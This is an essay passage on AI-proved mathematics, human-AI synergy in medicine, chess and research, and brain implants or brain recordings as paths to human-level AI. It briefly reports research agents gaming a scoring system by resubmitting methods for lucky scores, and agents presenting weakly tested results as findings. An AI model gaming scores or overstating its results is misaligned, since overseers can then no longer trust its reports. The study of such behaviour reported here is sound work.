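Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a mathematician still has to read the statement to check that it matches the problem people wanted to solve. Suppose someone formalized Fermat's last theorem and accidentally allowed *n* to be 2. A machine could disprove that version with 3² + 4² = 5², and Lean would accept the disproof. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after OpenAI's release, nobody had yet confirmed that the release's formal statements matched the original problems.

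A proof can also differ from the paper that comes with it. In September OpenAI announced a solution to a version of the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the paper with the Lean code and found that they did not match. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a solution. OpenAI replied that its models might have found two different proofs.

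Some claims have been checked much less. OpenAI says its model has proved part of the Yang-Mills problem, which asks for a firm mathematical basis for a theory that physicists already use. But OpenAI has kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists examine it, so the claim adds nothing to the evidence until other people can read the proof.

The best-checked result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude and released the proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean code. The organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof within about a day, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

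Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second checker, which other programmers wrote independently, found no errors. Colleagues of Alpöge's have since used Claude to produce a version of about 76,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Rubinstein's checks of that version also found no errors.

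But a mathematician and an AI did this work together. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof depends on a technique from calculus that fails on whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced it with a series of transformations, and that Claude worked out how many the argument needed. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts it had worked out.

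The evidence is therefore mixed. The proof that outsiders have checked most thoroughly involved a very able mathematician, while the results that OpenAI attributes to its model alone have had less scrutiny. Even so, the October proofs that have Lean certificates are hard to dismiss. By July, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) had concluded that AI systems had made significant contributions to research mathematics on their own.

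If intuition means choosing an approach that turns out to work, Nicolelis's prediction has failed. Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution to an Erdős problem that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to it before. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems.

People who accepted that machines might solve such problems also underestimated how soon they would. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* notes that some forecasters had expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unsolved until 2035. In October 2026 Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, suggested that people and AI might prove it by 2050.

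### What the sceptics may have meant

Nicolelis could answer that choosing a successful approach doesn't require intuition as he meant it, since a machine might try a huge number of approaches and keep the one that worked without any sense of why. Mathematicians have raised similar doubts. One told Scientific American that the correct AI solutions he had seen had "the flavor of 19th-century mathematics", whereas he and his colleagues were trying to build 21st-century mathematics.

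Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the Riemann proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it rests on structures that people built. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, adds that she sees mathematics as a way of building and understanding such structures, not only of proving results. She is right that the proof relies on people's earlier work, but Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem did too, and nobody takes that as a sign that he lacked intuition.

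It would be stronger evidence of a limit if AI proofs never contained a new idea that others could use. It is too early to say whether Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis contains one. Tao said in March that mathematicians prize the problem partly because they expect a proof to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide to the proof with help from three AI systems, but the guide's argument still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not fully prove.

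These systems are weak at explanation. According to Infobae, Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of OpenAI's manuscripts as AI rubbish and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), another mathematician describes a colleague who could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Nicolelis's prediction that computers would write drier and poorer prose than people has held up rather well here. The manuscripts are weaker evidence of a permanent limit, since OpenAI selected them for their results and has promised to improve the writing.

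Success in mathematics may also be a poor guide to performance in other work. Understanding AI raises the possibility that a model could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. One plausible reason is that mathematics provides faster and clearer feedback. A computer can check a proof in minutes or hours, so developers can let a model attempt millions of problems and reward what works. A wedding takes months to plan and happens once, and guests may disagree about whether it went well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes a post in which Yudkowsky similarly expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test".

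If he is right, current systems are weakest where results are hard to check because of a limitation in how developers train them. A special property of brains would produce a different pattern. Someone who believes in such a property could still predict which tasks depend on it, then see whether machines keep failing at those tasks once developers can give them feedback.

Setting the questions is another task that people once reserved for themselves, and Licklider assigned it to the human partner in 1960. According to Infobae, several mathematicians suspect that the model itself proposed some of the problems in OpenAI's October release. They doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them, because the problems are so specialised or go against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked, so this is unconfirmed.

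Searle's argument is compatible with all of these results. He granted that the man in the Chinese Room could give perfect answers, and a man following a different rule book could presumably write out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without understanding it. A machine's failure to prove the hypothesis would not have supported his argument, since almost everyone who understands what a prime number is would also fail.

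## Whether people and AI together outperform AI alone

An AI that can prove theorems by itself might still prove more with a mathematician's help. Testing this requires measuring the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. If a doctor diagnoses 70 per cent of her patients correctly without an AI and 85 per cent with one, the improvement is called augmentation. But if the AI alone diagnoses 90 per cent correctly, there is no synergy, because the doctor and AI together do worse than the AI by itself.

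### When overruling an AI helps

In many jobs an AI proposes an answer and a person accepts or changes it. Let *a* be the share of answers the AI gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the person corrects, and *s* the share of its correct answers that she spoils. Together they get this share right:

a × (1 − s) + (1 − a) × c

The pair beats the AI only if she corrects more errors than she spoils correct answers:

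(1 − a) × c > a × s

Suppose the doctor checks 1,000 diagnoses from an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time. She corrects 30 per cent of its 100 errors, which is 30 diagnoses, and wrongly changes 5 per cent of its 900 correct answers, which is 45. The pair is right 88.5 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the AI alone. She is six times as likely to change a wrong diagnosis as a right one, but the AI gives nine times as many right ones.

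| AI alone | Errors corrected per 1,000 | Correct answers spoiled per 1,000 | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90 | 35 | 75.5% |
| 80% | 60 | 40 | 82% |
| 90% | 30 | 45 | 88.5% |
| 99% | 3 | 49.5 | About 94.4% |

At these rates, she corrects as many answers as she spoils when the AI is right about 86 per cent of the time. To improve on the 99 per cent AI, she would have to be more than 99 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. Her skill is the same in every row of the table, but a better AI leaves her fewer errors to find.

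The rates probably wouldn't stay the same in practice. A doctor who knew the AI was nearly always right might overrule it less often. She would then change fewer correct answers to wrong ones, but also fix fewer errors. A better AI's remaining errors may also be harder for her to spot.

Counting right answers treats all mistakes as equally bad, but they rarely are. Suppose a doctor reviewing an AI's diagnoses corrects 30 errors but changes 45 right answers to wrong ones. If the 30 errors were missed cancers, and her 45 mistakes only sent healthy people for a second scan, most hospitals would want her to keep reviewing the AI's diagnoses.

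A hospital could also let her overrule the AI only in cases where it was likely to be wrong. Suppose the AI, which is right 99 per cent of the time, makes ten errors in every 1,000 cases and can flag ten cases that include five of those errors. On average she would correct 1.5 of the five errors and spoil 0.25 of the five correct answers, so the pair would do slightly better than the AI alone. If the AI had to flag 50 cases to include the same five errors, she would spoil more than two correct answers on average, and the pair would do worse than the AI alone.

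### Chess with a computer

Chess players have partnered with computers long enough to see how the human contribution changed as the machines improved. In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match in León, Spain, in which each player had a PC running a chess program of his choice. He called this "Advanced Chess" and later explained in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) that he wanted to combine the best of people and machines to produce the highest level of chess ever played.

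Kasparov's opponent was Veselin Topalov of Bulgaria. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten him 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess, but when both used computers they drew 3–3. The programs caught both players' tactical mistakes, which cancelled Kasparov's advantage in calculation. Kasparov thought the games were far from perfect, partly because the players had little time to consult their computers. Neither player faced a computer playing alone, so the match did not test whether a person with a computer plays better than a computer alone.

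In 2005, the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" chess tournament, which people and computers could enter in any combination. The strongest computer entries were two versions of Hydra, a machine built for chess, running on 16 and 32 processors. According to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005), both were eliminated before the quarter-finals. Kasparov reports that a strong player with a fairly weak laptop was too good for Hydra, and that teams of people and machines dominated even the strongest computers.

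The winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398, and reports that some of their grandmaster opponents were rated 1,000 points higher. Using three ordinary computers, they beat the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and a strong colleague 2.5–1.5 in the final. Some spectators suspected that Kasparov was secretly helping them, which he denied.

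Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually began with three or fewer possible moves, drawn from their own experience or from moves their programs agreed on. They each explored different continuations, then compared how two programs, Shredder and Fritz, evaluated the promising ones. They had also studied how each program evaluated particular kinds of position.

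Preparation mattered too. Stephen had played hundreds of practice games online to test ideas in the opening they used in the third game of the final. In that game they played a strong move he had found in a correspondence game from a few months earlier. Seven moves later, nearly every program recommended advancing a pawn. They moved their queen instead, because they thought this would force Dobrov to put his queen on a worse square, and they went on to win.

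Kasparov concluded that weak players with a machine and a good way of working could beat a strong computer, and even strong players who used their machines less well. Cramton and Stephen's method also fits the calculation about the doctor. When Shredder and Fritz disagreed, that suggested one of them might be wrong, so Cramton and Stephen could use their own judgement mainly in those positions, where it was less likely to do harm.

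The evidence of synergy from move quality is more mixed. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses a much later program, Stockfish 4, to assess games from eight freestyle tournaments held between 2005 and 2008 and games that computers played alone in the same years. Freestyle teams take 85 of the top 100 places when it ranks performances by how often the moves matched Stockfish's choices, but they do slightly worse than the computers when it ranks performances by the average size of the mistakes. Some of the best computer games allowed more thinking time than the teams had, so the comparison may be a little unfair to the teams.

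### What happened as the programs improved

The human partner's job soon shrank. According to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), it was mainly to decide which program to follow when the programs disagreed, and for years the programs have been too strong for this to make sense. Differences between strong programs have recently made choosing among them useful again, but another program now does the choosing.

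Correspondence chess gives people a better chance to contribute, because players have days to think about each move and may use any program they like. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes how he used to win by researching more than his opponents. In 2017 he beat the Russian champion with a move he had prepared before the game. Edwards thought of the move himself and a computer confirmed that it worked, but other people and programs had overlooked it because at first it seems to lose a piece.

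Such wins have become very rare. Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, says that strong events now regularly end without a single win. One of his own wins in that championship came from a clerical error. *Stockfish vs. Stockfish* (2023) excludes the games of a player who withdrew and one game in which someone resigned a level position. Of the remaining 119 games, only three had a winner. Two of those were decided by a single blunder, and in at least one case the blunder was a person entering the wrong move. Human slips may therefore have decided more games in this championship than human insight did.

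Edwards's game against Sergey Osipov is the best evidence that people can still add something. Edwards saw that he could win if he forced Osipov to advance a particular pawn several squares. He spent 37 moves forcing it to b5, a plan that went much further ahead than programs normally look. But forcing the pawn's next advance would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or another pawn move, and the rules would then have allowed a draw. Edwards tried another approach, but the game still ended in a draw.

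Participants in an online discussion, *do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, disagreed about what this meant. One argued that a sequence of moves must be inferior if a superhuman program would never consider it. Another replied that Stockfish would have "flailed around" because it couldn't detect that the pawn could be forced forward. A third proposed a direct test in which Edwards, with his usual equipment, would play against an unmodified program operated by a novice.

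The high number of draws is hard to interpret. It could mean that people no longer add anything, or that the programs play so well that even a useful human contribution cannot turn a draw into a win. The Spectator notes that strong programs also draw most of their games against one another. The organisers of the Top Chess Engine Championship address this by starting games from risky, unbalanced positions, and a tournament for people with computers could do the same.

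### The pattern in other kinds of work

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare tasks as different as diagnosing patients and classifying pictures, it used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. A value of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

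| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better partner, all tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the person was the better partner | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was the better partner | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
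| The same, for creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

AI usually helped people, but the pair usually did worse than the better partner alone. People gained most when the AI was better than they were (0.74), but in those cases the pair did worse than the AI alone.

One group of researchers in the analysis gave people the same kind of help from an AI on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. In identifying birds from pictures, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI.

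The AI made 27 errors per 100 answers in both tasks. In the bird task, people and the AI together made only ten, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the 27 errors (63 per cent), and more if they changed any correct answers to wrong ones. In the review task, people changed four more answers per 100 from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the AI. People were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews, so they had little basis for overruling the AI.

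In more than 95 per cent of the pairs, the person made the final decision after hearing from the AI. Many researchers have tried to improve such decisions by having the AI explain its answers or state how confident it is, but neither made a significant difference on average. In three other experiments, the person and the AI were each assigned part of the task in advance. The average result was positive (0.22), but with so few experiments it could easily be due to chance.

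The gain for creative tasks could also be due to chance, because its confidence interval includes zero, but the difference between creative tasks and decision tasks is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that someone making a picture or writing a report can supply the main idea and leave the routine detail to the AI, so each does what it does best. In most of the decision tasks, both did the whole job, and the person then had to choose between the two answers.

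These experiments are fairly old, and about 85 per cent of the results concerned choices among fixed options. They also left out any task that the person or the AI could not attempt alone, so they might miss pairs that achieve something neither could alone. Relative ability probably matters more as AI improves. If an AI overtakes people at identifying birds, the task moves from the group where adding a person improved the results to the group where it usually made them worse.

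### People and agents in AI research

Research is a demanding test for AI because researchers have no list of answers to choose from. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's AI agents were doing 3.1 working days of effort for every day its researchers worked. But people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. These figures cover the preceding six months, and OpenAI used an AI system to classify the tasks.

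The interventions show that people were still involved, but not how much they contributed. An intervention might have kept a task from failing, saved the agent ten minutes or made no difference. OpenAI could measure this by letting agents finish a random selection of the same tasks without help. Its researchers still set priorities, judged which results to pursue, and decided whether to release systems. High-level planning made up only a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote.

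In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents working almost entirely without people. They chose two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting changes in the data a model receives. They gave each paper's central question to an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to run the model and additional money for computing. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as if for the conference.

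The authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had searched the literature, repaired their computing environments and run hundreds of experiments with almost no human help. Their initial hypotheses were close to the authors' own, but the agents abandoned the promising ones after small, weak tests, then presented the negative results as findings. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

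The agents lacked, among other things, the judgement to start again. They had other AI systems review their drafts, and these systems identified many of the faults that the authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. A supervisor who typed "go back and test the first idea on a larger dataset" might have helped considerably, although Kirgis and colleagues did not test this. Their evidence is also limited to two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led to similar failures.

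Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, obtained a very different result with the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. They asked agents to find ways to train small language models out of bad behaviors, such as deceiving users or agreeing with whatever a user believes. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a method, trained a model with it for about half an hour, and received a score for how much of the problem the method had removed.

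For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the problems. They had up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The contest favored the agents, because they could learn from their scores while the people had to submit their ideas without testing them. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it somewhat. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the contest as a direct comparison between people and AI.

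They also came close to testing synergy when they compared 30 new runs that started from the researchers' ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups performed about equally well, so the human ideas added nothing measurable. But agents in both groups had read the same research written by people, so the experiment tested only whether a researcher's suggestion added to that. People had also chosen the problems and the tests, and had set the rules that another AI used to catch cheating. It caught cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, mostly resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

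The two studies are consistent if people contribute more when it is harder to tell good work from bad. The agents that received a score after every attempt could recover from a poor idea by trying another, while the agents writing papers had to judge for themselves whether their evidence was good enough, and did so badly. If developers find reliable ways to score open-ended research, people may lose part of their advantage there too.

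### Whether a closer link would help

All this evidence comes from people using screens and keyboards, or from agents working almost alone. None of it covers a much closer link, such as an implant that continuously exchanges information with an AI.

A faster link would let the doctor read the AI's diagnosis and send back her own sooner, but it would not by itself help her see which diagnoses were wrong. If she still corrected 30 per cent of the errors and made 5 per cent of the correct answers wrong, she would reach the same 88.5 per cent accuracy more quickly. This problem is separate from the time she adds to the work, because it would remain even if she answered instantly.

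A faster link between player and computer can improve accuracy when time is short. In León, it might have let Kasparov and Topalov check more moves before their clocks ran out. But correspondence players have days for each move, so the time they spend typing and looking at a screen hardly matters. If a slow interface were the main limit on what people contribute, they should still be adding a good deal to correspondence chess, and it is hard to find signs that they are.

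A closer link might raise the correction rate if it carried information that a screen cannot. For example, it might detect that the doctor hesitated before accepting a diagnosis and send the case to a colleague. She could press an "unsure" button instead, but only if she noticed her own doubt. An implant might also give her a better sense of how the AI reached its answer. The weak results for explanations are discouraging here, although those explanations had to fit on a screen.

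It might also lower the rate. Musk wants people to experience an AI's answers as their own thoughts, and people may be less likely to question a thought that seems to be their own than advice from a machine. If the doctor accepted every answer, she would neither correct the AI's errors nor overrule its correct answers, so the pair would be right exactly as often as the AI alone, even though she might feel far more capable.

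The calculation also assumes that the AI finishes its answer before the person judges it. In the exocortex that Sotala and Valpola propose, the brain and device would influence each other while forming an answer, so the AI might have no separate answer for the person to overrule. Together, they might solve problems that neither could attempt alone.

Researchers could test whether a closer link between people and AI helps by giving the same people the same AI and the same amount of time, with a keyboard for some tasks and the new link for others. They would also have to test the AI alone, because someone who did better with an implant than with a keyboard might still get worse results than the AI would by itself.

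## Implants and brain data as a means of building human-level AI

Coupling brains to computers could help people build human-level AI even if the finished machine worked just as well without a human connected to it. A company might train an AI on recordings from volunteers' brains, study the recordings to learn how the brain thinks, or give its own researchers implants to help them design AI faster.

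### Training AI on brain recordings

Language models learn mainly from what people have written. Donoso (2026) argues in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* that this leaves out much of the thinking behind the writing. For example, an engineer's report describes the bridge design she chose but may not mention the two she rejected in her head. Donoso, who works for a neurotechnology company, thinks brain recordings could supply some of what is missing. Because recordings are expensive, he would save them for the most valuable steps in training, such as showing a model how people reason through a hard problem.

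His paper is theoretical, but researchers have tried the basic technique on small models. Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, used functional MRI recordings of eight people, who had each listened to 6.4 hours of stories. The scanner took an image of their brain activity about every two seconds. The researchers fed the same stories to a speech model and added a layer that predicted the activity at 30,000 to 50,000 points in the brain's hearing and language areas. They then adjusted the model's connection strengths to reduce the error, which they calculated by adding up over all the points

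(predicted activity − recorded activity)²

The researchers tried this on three families of speech model. In two of them, the adjusted models matched new brain recordings 30 per cent better than before. All three families also improved at most ordinary speech tasks, especially those that depend on meaning. Shuffled recordings, which no longer matched the stories, did not produce these gains. The adjustment used only 6.4 hours of data, less than 0.7 per cent of the 960 hours of audio that developers had originally used to train two of the models.

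But these models were tiny by current standards and represented meaning poorly to begin with. In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) later combined data from three people who had each listened to about 16 hours of stories, and improved the models' match with brain activity by up to 50 per cent. On speech tasks, however, the resulting models did only as well as models trained to imitate Llama 2, an ordinary language model. The brain recordings may therefore have added little that the speech models couldn't have learned from a text model. To help build human-level AI, recordings would have to improve the best models, which have already learned from a vast amount of text.

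Neural networks can fail to recognise what is in a picture after changes too small for people to notice. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) lists four experiments in which researchers used recordings from the visual areas of mice or monkeys to make networks more robust. Accuracy on altered pictures rose by 9 to 37 per cent. But most such experiments use ordinary networks for comparison, although engineers already have a strong defence called adversarial training, in which they show a network altered pictures while it learns.

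Mineault and colleagues compared the two methods in a simulation, using a robust network as a stand-in for the brain. Under attack, a second network that learned only from the first one's answers was right 45 per cent of the time, rising to 62 per cent when it also copied the first network's internal activity. Adversarial training alone achieved 68 per cent, and combining it with copying added at most one per cent. In a further test with small photographs, the benefit of copying shrank and eventually disappeared as the researchers added noise to the activity, and real brain recordings are often very noisy.

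Neurons may not be much more robust than current networks. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) argues that adversarial training may already make networks as hard to disturb as neurons in a monkey's visual cortex. *A comment on Guo et al* (2022) objects that vision as a whole can be robust even if individual neurons are not. If so, a network that copied those neurons might still miss whatever makes a monkey's vision robust.

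### How much brain data there is

Tom's Hardware's *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models* reports that neurotechnology firms hold tens of millions of hours of customers' EEG recordings, and that several used them to train AI without clearly saying so in their privacy policies. By comparison, Whisper, one of the speech models that Moussa and colleagues adjusted, was trained on 680,000 hours of audio. But most consumer EEG devices have only one to six electrodes, and an hour of EEG from someone sleeping is much less useful to a language model than an hour of someone talking.

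Developers mostly use brain data to train AI to interpret brain signals. The start-up Piramidal trained a model on more than 4 million hours of EEG, then adapted it to detect seizures. In a pilot study, the model detected nine out of ten. Neuralink has over 50,000 hours of recordings from its participants' implants, according to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*. Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) reports that training on these recordings cut the calibration some participants need from ten minutes a day to about ten minutes a week. Less calibration makes the implants much more convenient, but this training doesn't produce a machine that can do mental work by itself.

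Conduit, a San Francisco start-up, has come closer to collecting the kind of data Donoso wants. According to TecnoAndroid's *AI e dati neurali*, Conduit recorded thousands of volunteers while they spoke or typed to a language model, and claims to have about 10,000 hours of data. It wants its AI to predict the meaning of what someone is about to express. Outsiders cannot yet check how well this works.

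Even Neuralink's collection is small compared with the trillions of words that developers use to train large language models. If its participants had sent 10 bits per second, close to the company's record of 11.32, throughout all 50,000 hours, they would have sent 1.8 billion bits. At one bit per character, that is roughly 300 million words of English. One trillion words is more than 3,000 times as much.

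This counts only the commands people sent. As Donoso could point out, the recordings may contain much more, but a model would have to separate the extra information from the noise before it could learn from it. Donoso also thinks developers may run short of human writing, which would make other sources more valuable.

Mineault and colleagues think brain data would be worth collecting if it revealed something that behaviour doesn't, or if it provided more information for the money. Brain data seems unlikely to become the cheaper source of information soon. The best results for decoding language in their survey were about 13 bits per second from implanted electrodes and 7 from functional MRI. They cite an estimate that people speak at about 39 bits per second, and a microphone costs far less than a scanner or an operation.

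### Learning human values from the brain

People's behaviour may be a poor guide to their values. Developers now train an AI to give answers that people rate highly, but someone may give a high rating to a confident, polite answer without noticing that it is wrong. Donoso suggests supplementing these ratings with signals from brain areas that respond to rewards and to how much a person wants something. Some of these areas respond automatically, so their signals might show a reaction that the person's rating leaves out.

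*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026) describes a simple version, in which software used people's EEG to estimate how satisfied they were with computer-generated images, then used those estimates to guide further image generation.

But liking a picture is very different from having a value. niplav doubts that the brain keeps people's ultimate aims separate from their plans for achieving them, and cites a 2021 paper by Hayden and Niv to support the view that values may have no single location. Donoso himself lists five brain areas involved in valuing things. Activity in one changes with the person's current state, such as whether they have just eaten, and activity in another changes with how much self-control they are using. He would record all five at once to account for such effects.

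Better recordings might reveal conflicts between a person's cravings and her intentions, but somebody would still have to decide which of them an AI should respect. For example, if a smoker is trying to quit, her brain may respond strongly to a cigarette even though she wishes it didn't. An AI that learned only from that response would offer her one, while an AI that asked her would not.

There is little experimental evidence on moral questions. Mineault and colleagues cite one attempt to adjust language models using brain recordings of people making moral decisions. It produced no benefit, possibly because there were too few recordings.

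### From recordings to theories and copies of the brain

Brain recordings have already helped AI by improving theories of the brain. In the late 1950s and the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel used electrodes to study how cats' brains process images, and found that they do so in stages. Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) credit this work with inspiring convolutional networks, which detect simple features such as edges and combine them into more complex ones. Much of the progress in computer vision relied on these networks.

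Recent language models seem to draw less on neuroscience. Shankar and colleagues describe attention, the mechanism by which a language model gives some words more weight than others, as mirroring processes in the brain, but that resemblance doesn't show that engineers took the idea from the brain. Neuroscientists are also learning from AI. IBM's *The brain in the machine* describes TRIBE v2, a Meta model that predicts people's brain activity as they watch films, listen to speech or read. Because measuring real brains is expensive, researchers can use its predictions to choose which experiments to run.

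Bostrom suggested in The Conversation that programmers might need only a few more of the brain's basic principles to build human-level AI, and could adapt them for computers without copying the biological details. He disliked this approach because programmers might succeed without properly understanding what they had built. Better implants could help researchers find such principles, but nobody knows whether any important ones are missing, or whether developers would find them sooner by experimenting with AI directly.

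Whole-brain emulation would copy a particular brain. Bostrom describes how technicians would freeze the brain, cut it into thin slices and scan them with microscopes, so that software could trace the connections between neurons. Programmers would add models of how each type of neuron works and run the result on a powerful computer. This would need very advanced technology but no deep new theory. The map of connections comes from a dead brain, so implants could not supply it, but their recordings from living brains could help programmers check the neuron models.

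Mineault and colleagues estimate that the number of neurons researchers can record at once with electrodes doubles about every 5.2 years, and they expect recordings of 10,000 neurons to be common by 2035. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Going from 10,000 to all of them would take another 23 doublings, or about 120 years at that rate. The number researchers can record with light doubles every 1.6 years, but they use this method mainly in animals whose neurons they have modified to glow.

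An emulation may not require recording every neuron at once. Precision Neuroscience (2026), an implant company, is combining recordings from many patients into an atlas that it hopes will eventually cover the whole brain. The atlas so far includes 70 patients and just over 180 hours of brain recordings with matching data on behaviour. Combining recordings from different people makes it harder to copy one person's mind, but could still help researchers find principles that all brains share.

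Bostrom expected work on emulation would probably lead to brain-inspired AI before it produced even a crude copy of a person. Implants could contribute to human-level AI in this way, but only if developers using ordinary methods had not already built it. Mineault and colleagues report that participants in a recent workshop judged emulation potentially the most useful neuroscience approach to making AI safe, and the least feasible.

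### Enhanced researchers

Despite his doubts about implants, Bostrom wrote in The Conversation that enhancing people first was perhaps the most attractive path to superintelligence, though he was thinking of genetic engineering and better institutions. He thought enhancement would "hasten the day when machines overtake us", because smarter people would make faster progress in computer science. He still favoured it because he wanted more competent people to manage the change.

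Musk wants implants to stop AI from leaving people behind, but an implant that made people much better at thinking would also be useful to AI researchers. niplav points out that people working on AI safety would not necessarily get implants before people making AI more capable. If both groups became more intelligent but no wiser, safety research would gain no advantage. A company could supply only safety researchers, but it would have to turn away many of its most eager customers.

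For now, AI is a much more practical way to speed up AI research than brain implants or genetic enhancement. No implant has yet made a healthy person better at thinking, and genetically enhanced children would have to grow up before they could do research. AI agents already do a large share of the research at OpenAI. A company with enough computers can also start a thousand more agents in an afternoon, while every researcher who received an implant would need surgery.

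More effort doesn't always produce better research, as the two rejected papers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment show. An implant that improved a researcher's judgement might therefore be valuable even in a laboratory with many AI agents. But the researcher would still have to wait for experiments to run, as Chen and colleagues' agents did.

### What current AI has relied on

Current AI progress does not appear to have depended on brain implants in people. Donoso, who would like developers to use brain recordings, says that today's language models are never trained on them. Developers rely on text, people's ratings and problems whose answers a computer can check. Neuroscience provided some of the ideas behind neural networks, but the recordings that inspired convolutional networks were made in animals, decades before current systems existed.

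Enhanced researchers have not contributed either, unless the term includes researchers who use AI. Many now use existing AI systems to help build new ones. This kind of coupling may well be bringing human-level AI closer, but it happens through screens and keyboards rather than implants.

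## What each position implies for whether machines replace people

Researchers who use AI to build better AI may be helping to make machines that can work without them. Whether machines will also be able to do without everyone else depends partly on whether there is a limit to what digital hardware can do, and on whether coupling people with AI works. But each position implies less about replacement than its holders tend to assume.

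### What each position leaves for people to do

If digital hardware has fundamental limits, as Nicolelis believes, people will still be needed for work beyond those limits. They could still lose all other work, because a machine can replace a worker without having human-like intelligence. For example, lift operators could calm a frightened child or guess where a lost visitor wanted to go. Push-button lifts could do neither, but they took passengers to the right floor, so building owners stopped hiring operators.

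Suppose ten clerks at an insurance company spend 80 per cent of their time on routine claims and the rest on unusual ones, which require an ability that no machine can ever have. If a machine handles the routine claims, enough work remains for two clerks. The company would need five times as much business to keep all ten. Most of the clerks may therefore lose their jobs even though there is a ceiling on what machines can do.

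Searle's argument gives workers no reason to think their jobs are safe, because it concerns whether machines understand rather than how well they perform. Anyone who wants to reassure workers by arguing that machines have limits has to name an ability that machines lack and that affects results, then show that employers will pay many people to use it.

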